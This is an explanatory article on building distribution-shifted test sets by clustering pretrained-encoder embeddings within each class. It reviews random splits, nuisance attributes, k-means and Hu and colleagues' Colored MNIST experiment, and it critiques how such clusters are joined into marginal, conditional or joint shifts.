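# Building distribution-shifted test sets by clustering learned embeddings

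## Test accuracy, distribution shift and unlabelled nuisance attributes

A distribution-shifted test set is a collection of labelled examples that differs systematically from a model's training data. Researchers use such sets to estimate how a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes) will perform on kinds of data that were not in its training set. To build one, they usually need a record of what varies in the data, such as the hospital that produced each scan or the scenery behind the animal in each photograph. Cluster splits do not require that record, because a researcher instead passes every input through a pretrained network, groups the inputs for which it produces similar features, and holds out some of the groups as the test set.

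### What a random split estimates

Researchers ordinarily measure test accuracy on a random split. They shuffle the labelled data, train on the larger part and test on the rest, usually keeping each class's proportion the same in both parts. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Take a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Its makers have 10,000 labelled photographs and set 1,000 aside for testing. The score on those 1,000 is an average, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the empirical error:

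$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_m}{m},$$

where $f$ is the model, $m$ the number of test photographs and $\ell_i$ the penalty for the model's prediction on the $i$-th of them. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\hat{R}$ is the share of mistakes and $1-\hat{R}$ is the accuracy. What the makers want to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell]$, which is the average penalty over an unlimited supply of new photographs from the same distribution.

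Test accuracy is a sound estimate of true accuracy if the test photographs played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A thousand is plenty here, because if the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points.

So a random split gives a good estimate of in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. But that distribution depends on how the dataset was produced, and none of the three conditions concerns the photographs that people will later give the classifier. If the dataset came from a summer photography site and users take pictures with their phones in January, they need a classifier with good out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different distribution. A random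 split does not estimate this, even with a very large test set.

### Relevant features and nuisance attributes

A cat detector can become less accurate when the season changes, even though a cat in the snow is still a cat. To explain this, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, divide the properties of an input into relevant features, which determine the label, and irrelevant ones. A cat's coat and markings are relevant, while the background and whether the cat is jumping or asleep are irrelevant. An irrelevant feature is more commonly called a nuisance attribute, meaning a property that varies across inputs but should not affect the label. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the example of mammograms labelled as cancer or benign, where the hospital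 that took the image is a nuisance attribute.

The "should" in that definition is a human judgement that training does not enforce. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training data. If most cats in that data lie on sofas and most dogs stand on grass, a sofa is good evidence of a cat, and the network will tend to use it.

Wiles and colleagues put the matter formally. An example has attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, one of which is the label, and the joint distribution of attributes and input $x$ factors as

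$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

They assume that only the first factor changes between training and test. Cats on snow look the same in both collections and are merely more common in one of them. With a label $y$ and a single nuisance attribute $a$, accuracy is then a weighted average over combinations of the two,

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_{y,a} p(y,a)\,\text{Acc}(y,a),$$

and a shift changes the weights. Suppose 95% of the training photographs show a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and the classifier gets 99% of such photographs right but only 40% of the others. A random split will report about 96%. Among users whose photographs divide evenly between the usual and the unusual combinations, the same classifier scores 69.5%. A background that never occurs in the dataset is worse still, because it has no weight at all in the random test and the classifier's accuracy on it could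 be anything.

In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) measured falls of this kind on real photographs. They used Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images tagged with the objects they contain. In every run, they trained a classifier on 400 photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats always taken from pictures with sofas or beds, and tested it on the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. Only the setting of the training dogs varied. Liang and Zou calculated the distance between that setting and the shelf photographs from how much the tagged groups of images overlap, directly or through other groups.

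| Objects in the training dogs' photographs | Distance from the test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 0.844 |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 0.605 |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 0.357 |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 0.240 |

Since all the test photographs show dogs, the last figure means that the classifier mistook about three out of four of them for cats, which is much worse than tossing a coin. Sampling noise on 129 photographs is around four points, so it cannot explain the fall. The growing distance between the training dogs and the test dogs may not explain all of it either, because the link between background and label gets stronger at the same time. In the first row, both species appear with beds, so the background says little about the label. By the last row, cats appear with furniture and dogs with water.

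A random split can also hide differences between models. Hu and colleagues trained six networks to classify celebrity faces by gender, then changed how hair colour correlated with gender in the test data (a conditional shift, in their terms). Average accuracy was 99.13% in distribution and 28.34% out of distribution. The network with the lowest in-distribution score came second on the shifted test, and the highest-scoring one came second to last. The in-distribution ranking means little, since all six scores were within about a percentage point of one another. Scores on the shifted test ranged from 22% to 38%, a spread that could not have been predicted from the in-distribution scores.

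### Shifted tests from new places and from annotated attributes

One way to build a shifted test set is to collect data from a different source. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of this kind in *WILDS*. Every example is a triple $(x, y, d)$, where the domain $d$ is the example's source, such as one of 323 automatic wildlife cameras or one of five hospitals. In the hospital dataset, the task is to spot tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training set. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one, a drop of 22.9 percentage points, although repeated training runs varied by five or six points. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops and left out several real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, so 22.9 points should not be taken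 as typical. Some of the gap could also arise because one hospital's slides are harder than another's for any model.

The annotation in this case is a domain label for each example, which is easy to record during collection but often impossible to recover afterwards. The data must also come from several sources. The builder of the test has little control over what changes, because moving to a new hospital changes the patients, the slide staining and the equipment all at once.

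The alternative is to resample a single dataset. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) divides the field's benchmarks in roughly this way, into collections from distinct domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and datasets built around a misleading correlation, often with attribute annotations.

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, turned resampling into a general tool. The user sets the class imbalance, the attribute imbalance, and the share of training examples in which the class and the attribute agree. The program calculates how many examples each combination needs and draws that many from the source. For example, a user might want 400 training photographs with equal numbers of cats and dogs, equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, and 90% of the photographs showing either a cat indoors or a dog outdoors.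 The program would then draw 180 cats indoors, 20 cats outdoors, 20 dogs indoors and 180 dogs outdoors. The test set contains the four combinations in equal numbers.

Liang and Zou ran an experiment very close to this one, with 1,700 training photographs and a balanced test set of 576. When they lowered the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs in training from 12% to 1%, average accuracy under ordinary training fell from 0.840 to 0.759, and accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of animal and setting fell from 0.715 to 0.562.

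Resampling lets the builder control what changes and by how much, but it requires an attribute label as well as a class label on every example. Jiang and Teney could use CelebA, a set of celebrity face images with 40 annotated attributes each, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled with the demographic groups they mention. Few datasets have comparable labels, and researchers go back to the same ones. *HSFM* (2026) and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still use the MetaShift images of cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, now testing on photographs of both animals with shelves. The *HSFM* version has 1,123 training images.

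The obvious reason that labels for nuisance attributes are scarce is cost, which is also the reason given in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). Someone has to look at every example again for each attribute. The labels that do exist can be poor. In *Exploiting non-i.i.d. data towards more robust machine learning algorithms*, Casteels and Hellinckx (2020) found the labels in a collection of cat photographs sorted into 67 breeds too inaccurate to build a test on. Even with more funding, annotators can only mark attributes that someone has thought to list. For example, a classifier may rely on the colour balance of a certain camera, and perfect labels for background and pose would not reveal this.

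### Encoders, embeddings and k-means

Inputs contain the background, lighting and pose even without annotations. The difficulty is sorting inputs by such properties when nobody has named them. Raw pixels are a poor basis for sorting, since moving a dog a few centimetres across the frame changes thousands of pixel values without changing anything of interest.

An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into a vector of features, called the input's embedding. Casteels and Hellinckx used ResNet-50, a standard image network, to embed 22,844 photographs of cats and 20,580 of dogs. They resized each photograph, cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels and fed it through the network without its last layer, which converts features into class scores. This reduced the roughly 150,000 colour values in each cropped photograph to 2,048 numbers. Photographs that the network processes in similar ways get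 embeddings that lie close together.

K-means is a common method for finding groups among such points. The user picks the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Choose $k$ points as the starting centres.
2. Assign every embedding to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it.

It repeats the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing. The quantity it tries to make small is the within-cluster sum of squares, which EPFL's *k-means*, a course page from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives as the objective. It adds up the squared distance from each embedding to the mean of its own cluster:

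$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is here the $i$-th of $n$ embeddings, $c(i)$ is the cluster it belongs to and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the mean of that cluster. Take the four numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, with $k=2$ and starting centres at 1 and 2. The first pass puts 1 in a cluster of its own and the other three together, which moves the centres to 1 and 7 and gives a sum of 38. On the second pass 2 goes over to the lower cluster, the centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the sum falls to 1. A third pass changes nothing.

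Neither step can raise the sum of squared distances, so k-means always converges, but sometimes to a poor clustering. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit high, and the two centres start at the midpoints of the long sides, the algorithm stops at once. Each cluster spans the full width, and the sum is 16. Pairing the points at each end would give a sum of 1. Different starting centres can therefore produce different test sets from the same data when the test sets are built from k-means clusters.

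K-means does not use class or attribute labels. It groups images that are close together in the embedding space, and those groups could reflect background, breed, pose or some unnamed mixture. If it runs on cats and dogs together, the clusters may just be the cats and the dogs, and holding one out would produce a test set with a single class.

An ordinary dataset contains only the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, with no domain $d$ or attribute $a$. A researcher must therefore use the inputs and class labels alone to split the pairs into training and test data, so that both classes appear on both sides but the nuisance attributes differ between them. A random split does not achieve this, because it gives both sides nearly the same mix of backgrounds.

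## Clustering within each class: the procedure and its first test on coloured digits

### A representation and a rule

Anyone who re-splits a dataset has to choose how to describe each example and which descriptions to hold out. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, write these choices as two functions. A characterization function $c$ maps each example $s$ in the dataset $\mathcal{S}$ to a representation $e = c(s)$, and a splitting function $f$ assigns the example to one side or the other according to that representation:

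$$c:\mathcal{S}\to\mathcal{E}, \qquad f:\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{SEEN},\text{UNSEEN}\}.$$

Models train only on the SEEN examples. In the hospital test from the previous section, $c$ returns the hospital and $f$ sends one hospital's images to the test set. In a random split, $f$ ignores $e$. In a cluster split, $c$ is an encoder, and $f$ clusters the embeddings and holds out some of the clusters. This $f$ needs the whole dataset, because an embedding's cluster depends on where the other embeddings lie.

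Navarro and colleagues study trajectory prediction, which is forecasting where a vehicle will go from its recent movement, the road map and the surrounding traffic. They re-split about 45,000 recorded driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways. In two of the splits, $c$ returns a single number, either the count of road users with no influence on the car's behaviour or a score for how safety-critical the scene is, and $f$ holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest values. The third, called Environments, is a cluster split, in which $c$ converts each road map into a graph and the graph into an embedding. $f$ then groups the embeddings into ten clusters and holds out the clusters most clearly separated from the rest. The held-out scenes are mostly long, straight roads, while the training scenes have more junctions and turns.

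As a control, Navarro and colleagues split the scenes at random in the same proportions (70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing). Under the random split, the error in the final predicted position differed by only 0.6% on average between validation and test scenes. Under the Environments split, it was 13% higher on the held-out roads. A reference model that receives neither the map nor the other traffic made errors about 5% smaller on those roads than on the validation scenes, so the roads were not simply harder to predict. The 13% figure is uncertain because they trained each model only once per split and the results varied between models. One model's error rose by 37%, while the errors of the other three full models rose by between 8% and 17%.

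### Eight clusters per digit

Hu and colleagues had proposed a cluster split for labelled images five years earlier. They described the resulting shifts as implicit, meaning that the builder makes the training and test data differ without naming the attribute that changed.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits. The original version, which *Fishr* (2021) describes, has two classes (the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9) and two colours. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, and colour is strongly correlated with the label. Hu and colleagues instead kept the ten digits as separate classes and used red, yellow, green and blue, with each colour making up a quarter of each class. A digit's colour therefore gives no information about its label before the data is divided.

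Their procedure has five steps.

1. Embed every image with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, again leaving out the last layer.
2. Take the embeddings of one digit class at a time and divide them into eight clusters.
3. Order the eight clusters of each class by size.
4. Join the clusters that have the same rank. If $C_{y,j}$ is the cluster of rank $j$ in class $y$, the $j$-th sub-dataset is $D_j = C_{0,j}\cup C_{1,j}\cup\dots\cup C_{9,j}$.
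5. Train a classifier on one sub-dataset and test it on the other seven, then repeat with each of the others as the training set.

The result for each training set is an in-distribution accuracy and the average accuracy on the seven remaining sub-datasets.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs of cats, in clusters of 600, 300 and 100, and 1,000 of dogs, in clusters of 500, 400 and 100. The procedure joins the largest cat cluster with the largest dog cluster, and so on, so $D_1$ has 1,100 photographs, $D_2$ has 700 and $D_3$ has 200. The share of cats varies from 55% in $D_1$ to 43% in $D_2$. Because the procedure matches clusters only by size, it may put indoor cats together with outdoor dogs and accidentally link the background to the label.

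Hu and colleagues do not name their clustering algorithm or give the cluster sizes. They also do not say whether $D_1$ holds the largest or smallest clusters, though the results below fit the largest much better.

### Why the clustering stays within each class

Clustering all the digits at once could just group them by digit. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) ran k-means on embeddings of 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits from a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. They compared the clusters with the true labels using adjusted mutual information, which is around 0% for chance agreement and 100% for a perfect match. The score was 81%. If a researcher held out one of these clusters, the training set might lose nearly all of its 4s. The classifier would then fail on 4s for lack of examples, and the researcher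 couldn't tell from that failure whether it was sensitive to colour or handwriting.

Clusters do not always follow the label so closely. On photographs of house numbers, the same encoder and algorithm scored only 5%. Lowe and colleagues found that house-number clusters from encoders trained without labels corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits than to which digit was in the centre. A method that clusters all classes together may therefore hold out a class in one dataset and a colour in another.

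Clustering one class at a time avoids this, because the label is constant within each run and cannot separate the clusters. Every class then contributes to all eight sub-datasets. The clusters differ by some variation within the class, but this need not be a nuisance attribute. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through it, and the bar is part of the shape readers use to recognise the digit.

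Clustering within classes predates 2021. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced George, a training method that first trains a classifier and clusters each class in that classifier's feature space. It then trains again with the clusters as groups, to improve accuracy on the groups where the classifier does worst. Hu and colleagues instead used clusters to build tests, and took their features from an encoder that had not been trained on the digits.

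Later work does not always cluster within each class. In an appendix, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* describes splitting the CelebA face images into six clusters using DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. Clusters 3 and 6 are always the test set, and four different pairs of the remaining clusters serve as training sets. The appendix mentions no separate clustering for each class, so class proportions could differ between the training and test clusters, which could explain part of any fall in accuracy. The Environments split does not have this problem in the same form, because a trajectory predictor outputs a path rather than a class. The mix of paths can still differ between training and test sets, as it did when the held-out roads were mostly straight.

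### Results for ResNet18 and SqueezeNet

Hu and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, on the clustered digits. ResNet18 is a smaller network from the same family as the one that produced the embeddings. SqueezeNet has roughly a tenth as many parameters as ResNet18. The table shows percentages, except in the last column, which gives SqueezeNet's lead on the shifted test in percentage points.

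| Training set | ResNet18, in-distribution | ResNet18, shifted | SqueezeNet, in-distribution | SqueezeNet, shifted | SqueezeNet's lead, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 96.06 | 94.37 | 96.62 | 95.59 | 1.22 |
| D2 | 94.56 | 87.22 | 96.30 | 93.91 | 6.69 |
| D3 | 97.75 | 43.19 | 96.77 | 43.17 | −0.02 |
| D4 | 96.59 | 37.79 | 96.42 | 42.40 | 4.61 |
| D5 | 95.39 | 41.65 | 95.39 | 50.99 | 9.34 |
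| D6 | 94.67 | 56.17 | 94.67 | 59.14 | 2.97 |
| D7 | 91.84 | 43.60 | 94.56 | 61.75 | 18.15 |
| D8 | 79.07 | 34.86 | 86.05 | 43.14 | 8.28 |

The accuracy drop depends heavily on the training sub-dataset. ResNet18 loses less than two points when trained on D1 and almost 55 when trained on D3. Testing only D1 would have made both networks look robust, though neither looks robust when trained on D3.

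From these results, Hu and colleagues concluded that clustered data can measure out-of-distribution performance "to some extent" and that a small model seems better than a large one for recognising coloured digits.

### Few images or unfamiliar images

The weaker conclusion is partly right. If the eight sub-datasets were random samples, the expected accuracy drop would be close to zero whatever their size, because the held-out part of the training set and the other seven sub-datasets would all come from the same distribution. The drops for D3 to D8 range from 33 to 59 points, so the clusters must differ in some way that affects both networks' accuracy.

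It is much less clear what that difference is. Colored MNIST is a good test of the method because the colour of every digit is known, so counting the colours in each of the eight sub-datasets would have shown whether the clusters had separated them. Hu and colleagues report no such count and no other check of what the clusters contain. The drops could come from colour, from the thickness or slant of the strokes, or from a mixture.

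The size of the drops is also hard to interpret, because both the amount and the content of the training data change from row to row. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem in materials science in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*. Researchers in that field cluster the known materials, hold out one cluster and train a model on the rest to test whether it can predict the properties of an unfamiliar family of materials. K-means clusters of materials can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so holding out a very large one leaves little to train on. Durdy and colleagues warn that the score may then measure performance with a small training set instead of the ability to extrapolate.

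The digit experiment is more exposed to this than theirs, since it trains on one sub-dataset and tests on seven. The in-distribution accuracies suggest that the last sub-dataset, D8, was very small. They stay above 90% for both networks from D1 to D7, then fall to 79.07% for ResNet18 and 86.05% for SqueezeNet on D8. These tests involve no distribution shift, and too little training data would explain the drop, but this remains an inference without the cluster sizes.

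The printed percentages also suggest that the D8 test set was small. At least 43 images are needed to produce 79.07% (34 correct), and the same minimum applies to 86.05% (37 correct). A larger test set could give the same percentages, but it would be odd for two unrelated scores both to be multiples of 1/43. The same arithmetic gives 147 images for D7. If both networks were tested on the same 43 images, and these made up between a tenth and a fifth of D8, then the networks would have had between 170 and 390 training examples for all ten digits. SqueezeNet's seven-point in-distribution lead would amount to three images.

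The collapse between D2 and D3 could reflect a change in what the clusters contain, a sharp fall in their size, or both. ResNet18 has its best in-distribution score on D3, but that doesn't rule out an effect of size, because a network trained on little data can score very well in distribution and still do badly on shifted data. In the same paper's experiment with annotated colours, ResNet18 averaged 16% on the other three colours after training on 1,000 red digits and 73% after training on the full red set, though its accuracy on red digits was about 99% or higher both times.

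A size-matched random baseline would help to separate these explanations. For each sub-dataset, the researcher draws the same number of images of each digit at random from the whole collection, trains the same network on them and tests it on the rest. If a random sample the size of D8 gave 75% accuracy, training on images of one kind would explain the gap of about 40 points between that and ResNet18's 34.86%. If the random sample gave 45%, the gap would be only about ten points. Hu and colleagues did not run this comparison. The random split in *ControlledShifts* provides the equivalent baseline for driving scenes, since its training set is the same size as the one in Environments. Another remedy is a clustering method that controls the sizes of the sub-datasets directly.

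The published experiment also departs from practice by training each network on only one narrow part of the data, a harsher condition than most users will impose. Someone who wanted a digit classifier would train it on all the available digits. Holding out one sub-dataset and training on the other seven would be closer to that, and would leave far more training data in most rows.

### The case for the smaller model

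SqueezeNet has the higher shifted accuracy in seven of the eight rows and leads by an average of 6.4 points across all eight. Hu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so some of this lead could be luck in training, which affects shifted accuracy especially strongly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training examples. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training corpus, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on the different collection.

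Speech models and digit classifiers may not vary by the same amount, but only two of SqueezeNet's leads (on D5 and D7) are larger than 8.57 points. However, SqueezeNet would rarely lead this consistently by luck alone. If each row were a fair coin toss, it would come out ahead in at least seven of the eight about 3.5% of the time.

A more serious rival explanation is that small networks tend to do better when data are scarce, whether or not there is a shift. In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (2020), simple convolutional networks beat the more complex ResNet-20 by roughly ten points on small samples of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Their lead shrank as the samples grew, and ResNet-20 did better above 320 images per class. On house-number digits, ResNet-20 had caught up by about 80 images per class. *ML-based approach to classification and generation of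 structured light propagation* (2026) reports a similar crossover for ResNet-18 itself in classifying patterns of laser light. A simple network did slightly better with 25 training images per class, but ResNet-18 did better with 50 and 75.

The clustered digits fit this pattern fairly well. SqueezeNet's lead on the shifted tests averages 3.1 points from D1 to D4 and 9.7 points from D5 to D8, where the training sets are presumably smaller. On D7 and D8 it also leads in distribution, which a special resistance to shift would not explain. D5 fits less well, because the networks score equally in distribution but SqueezeNet still leads by nine points on the shifted test.

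Even the figures in that comparison are doubtful. The two networks have the same reported in-distribution accuracy on D5 (95.39%) and again on D6 (94.67%). They could easily tie once if the held-out parts contained only a few hundred images, but two ties in neighbouring rows are less likely, and a copying error is possible. The shifted accuracies in those rows differ, so an error in the in-distribution columns would change the accuracy drops but not SqueezeNet's leads.

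The recommendation of a small model also conflicts with some of the paper's results. When Hu and colleagues used the colour annotations and changed only the mix of colours between training and test, ResNet18 scored 49.51%, while two versions of SqueezeNet scored 37.07% and 26.83%. When they also changed the link between colour and digit, both versions of SqueezeNet scored higher than ResNet18. Whether the clustered test is more like the first or the second of these tests depends on how the four colours were distributed among D1 to D8.

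## How joining clusters across classes determines the shift

Clustering one class at a time produces a separate set of clusters for each class. The researcher then has to choose which clusters from different classes to put together in the training set, and this can change the kind of shift. For example, if red 3s are grouped with red 8s for training, the test digits appear in an unfamiliar colour, but if red 3s are grouped with green 8s, colour predicts the label in training and fails to in the test set.

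### Marginal, conditional and joint shift

To define the possible shifts, Hu and colleagues separate an input into its relevant features $r$ and its nuisance attribute $a$, and make three assumptions about how these relate to the label $y$.

1. The joint distribution of relevant features and labels, $p(r,y)$, is the same in training and test. If all Ragdoll cats have blue eyes in the training photographs, they also have blue eyes in the test photographs.
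2. Within a class, the relevant features and the nuisance attribute are independent, so $p(r,a\mid y)=p(r\mid y)\,p(a\mid y)$. For example, cats on snow have the same mix of coats as cats on sofas.
3. The class shares $p(y)$ are the same in training and test.

The second assumption lets them write the full distribution as

$$p(r,a,y)=\frac{p(r,y)\,p(a,y)}{p(y)}.$$

Since $p(r,y)$ and $p(y)$ stay fixed, any shift must come from $p(a,y)$, which factors again:

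$$p(a,y)=p(a)\,p(y\mid a).$$

A marginal shift changes $p(a)$ but not $p(y\mid a)$, a conditional shift changes $p(y\mid a)$ but not $p(a)$, and a joint shift changes both.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs photographed in cages, at home, on grass and on snow. If the available photographs cover only one or two of these backgrounds, the shift is marginal. If they cover all four, but every cat is in a cage or at home and every dog is on grass or snow, the shift is conditional. If some backgrounds are missing and the others are partly linked to the animal, the shift is joint.

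The third assumption restricts marginal shifts more than it might seem to. Because $p(y)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(y\mid a)$, changing how common each background is usually changes the class shares too, unless every background has the same mix of cats and dogs.

### A choice of clusters for each class

The same notation describes a cluster split. Suppose class $y$ has clusters $C_{y,1},\dots,C_{y,k}$, and cluster $j$ holds a share $w_{y,j}$ of the class. For each class, the researcher picks a set $T_y$ of clusters to train on. The training inputs of that class then follow

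$$p_{\text{train}}(x\mid y)=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_y} w_{y,j}\,p(x\mid C_{y,j})}{\sum_{j\in T_y} w_{y,j}},$$

and the test inputs follow the same formula with the remaining clusters. The split therefore changes $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class. It need not change $p(y)$, because the researcher can draw the same number of examples from every class on both sides.

If the clusters differ only in a nuisance attribute, the split changes only $p(a\mid y)$, so it fits one of the three categories. But if the barred 7s form their own cluster, the relevant features also change and the first assumption fails.

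The formula doesn't specify how the choice for one class should relate to the choice for another. In a hypothetical case, there are 100 examples each of the digits 3 and 8, and the clusters follow colour perfectly.

| Digit | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 |

If the researcher joins clusters by size rank, as Hu and colleagues did, the larger clusters form a training set of 60 red 3s and 60 green 8s. The test set has 40 green 3s and 40 red 8s. In both sets, half the digits are red and half are 3s, so $p(a)$ and $p(y)$ are the same. But the probability that a red digit is a 3 is 1 in the training set and 0 in the test set, so the shift is purely conditional. A classifier that used only colour would have 100% accuracy in distribution and 0% on the test set.

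If the researcher joins the clusters by colour instead, the red digits go into the training set and the green ones into the test set. The class shares would then be 60 to 40 in training and 40 to 60 in the test set, but keeping 40 digits from each cluster makes them equal. Colour is constant in training, so it gives no information about the label. The shift is in the marginal distribution of colour, and the test measures how well the classifier labels digits in a new colour.

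Without colour labels, the researcher can't tell which of these tests they have built. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 of the 3s has no relation to cluster 1 of the 8s. Ranking the clusters by size helps only if the same colours are common in every class. In the version of Colored MNIST that Hu and colleagues used, the colours are equally common, so clusters that followed colour exactly would be almost equal in size and their ranks would be close to random.

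An accidental link between colour and class becomes more likely as the number of classes grows. With two classes and two colour clusters in each, choosing one training cluster per class at random gives a single-colour training set half the time. With ten classes, only two of the 1,024 possible choices do. In the other 1,022, each digit appears in the test set in a colour that only other digits had in training, so a network that uses colour to rule out classes will always rule out the right one. With eight clusters per class, as in the experiment that produced D1 to D8, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to join them into eight sub-datasets.

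### Accuracy under each kind of shift

Hu and colleagues' experiments with annotated data show how much the kind of shift can matter. They trained gender classifiers on faces from a set of 9,600 CelebA images, with 1,200 for each combination of gender and hair colour (black, blond, brown or gray). For the marginal shift, they trained on black and blond hair and tested on brown and gray. For the conditional shift, hair colour was linked to gender in the training faces, and the link was reversed in the test faces. They built the same three kinds of shift from Colored MNIST. The table gives averages over six networks for CelebA and five for Colored MNIST, with the relative drop as a percentage of in-distribution accuracy.

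| Dataset | Shift | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Marginal | 97.85 | 87.81 | 10.26 |
| CelebA | Conditional | 99.13 | 28.34 | 71.41 |
| CelebA | Joint | 96.96 | 67.65 | 30.23 |
| Colored MNIST | Marginal | 93.88 | 37.90 | 59.63 |
| Colored MNIST | Conditional | 97.64 | 0.28 | 99.71 |
| Colored MNIST | Joint | 96.65 | 20.87 | 78.41 |

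On the faces, the conditional shift causes a relative drop about seven times as large as the marginal one. The two conditional accuracies are also far below chance, which is 50% for gender and 10% for digits. An unfamiliar colour alone could reduce accuracy to chance, but would be unlikely to push it this far below. Four colours cannot distinguish ten digits, so the digit classifiers must also have used shape to reach 97.64% in distribution. They probably used colour to narrow down the possible digits and shape to choose among those left.

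The joint shift falls between the other two even though it combines them, probably because it was milder. Hu and colleagues describe their marginal and conditional shifts as extreme and the joint one as less so. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* compares shifts using equal-sized training sets from CelebA and dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes. A spurious correlation between an attribute and the label, with 1% counterexamples in training, reduced accuracy more than missing and rare attribute values did together. Adding missing or rare values to the correlation made almost no further difference. Both papers therefore find that a misleading link is the most harmful kind of shift, and a researcher can create one by joining clusters badly.

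Networks also learn the two kinds of dependence at different speeds. When Hu and colleagues tracked ResNet18 through its first 1,000 training steps under the conditional shift, it soon reached 95% accuracy in distribution but only 20% on the shifted data. The shifted accuracy later recovered a little but stayed below 50%. Under the marginal shift, the gap was small and appeared later. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent converges too slowly to remove an irrelevant feature completely, even when that feature has no relation to the label. A simpler possibility is that training doesn't determine how the network handles colours absent from the training data.

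Even with perfect matching by colour, the result depends on the training colour. ResNet18 scored 85.75% on blue digits after training on the full set of red ones, but 22.19% on red digits after training on the full set of blue ones. Both tests are purely marginal and use the same digits in the same two colours.

The kind of shift can also change which model looks best. ResNeXt50 came fifth of the six face classifiers under the marginal shift and first under the conditional one, while DenseNet121 fell from second to fifth. The two rankings are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.03), but six networks are a small sample and some of the gaps are narrow. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* found, in contrast, that methods that helped against one shift tended to help against others. It compared 26 algorithms, including training methods and data augmentation,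 whereas this ranking covers only network architectures.

### Thinning clusters instead of removing them

These comparisons use extreme shifts, and milder ones can affect accuracy differently. Hu and colleagues also built four levels of marginal shift and six levels of conditional shift. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the marginal shift grew, but it changed little as the conditional shift grew until the strongest levels, where it dropped sharply. A crossed join may therefore reduce accuracy sharply only if the clusters follow colour closely.

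A cluster split can also produce intermediate levels of shift. In *Biquality Learning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2023) cluster each class with k-means and choose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. They then split each class's clusters by size into a larger and a smaller half. They keep every example in the larger clusters but only one in $\rho$ from the smaller ones, with $\rho$ ranging from 1 to 100. They cluster each dataset's input features, but the same procedure works on embeddings.

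In the red and green example, this rule produces the following training sets.

| $\rho$ | Red 3s | Green 3s | Red 8s | Green 8s | Share that are red 3s or green 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 10 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 60 | 94% |
| 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 98% |

The ratio controls how strongly colour predicts the label in training. The rule keeps the largest clusters of every class, so it can fail in the same way as joining by size rank. If red were the more common colour in both classes, the same values of $\rho$ would make green rare without strongly linking colour to the label.

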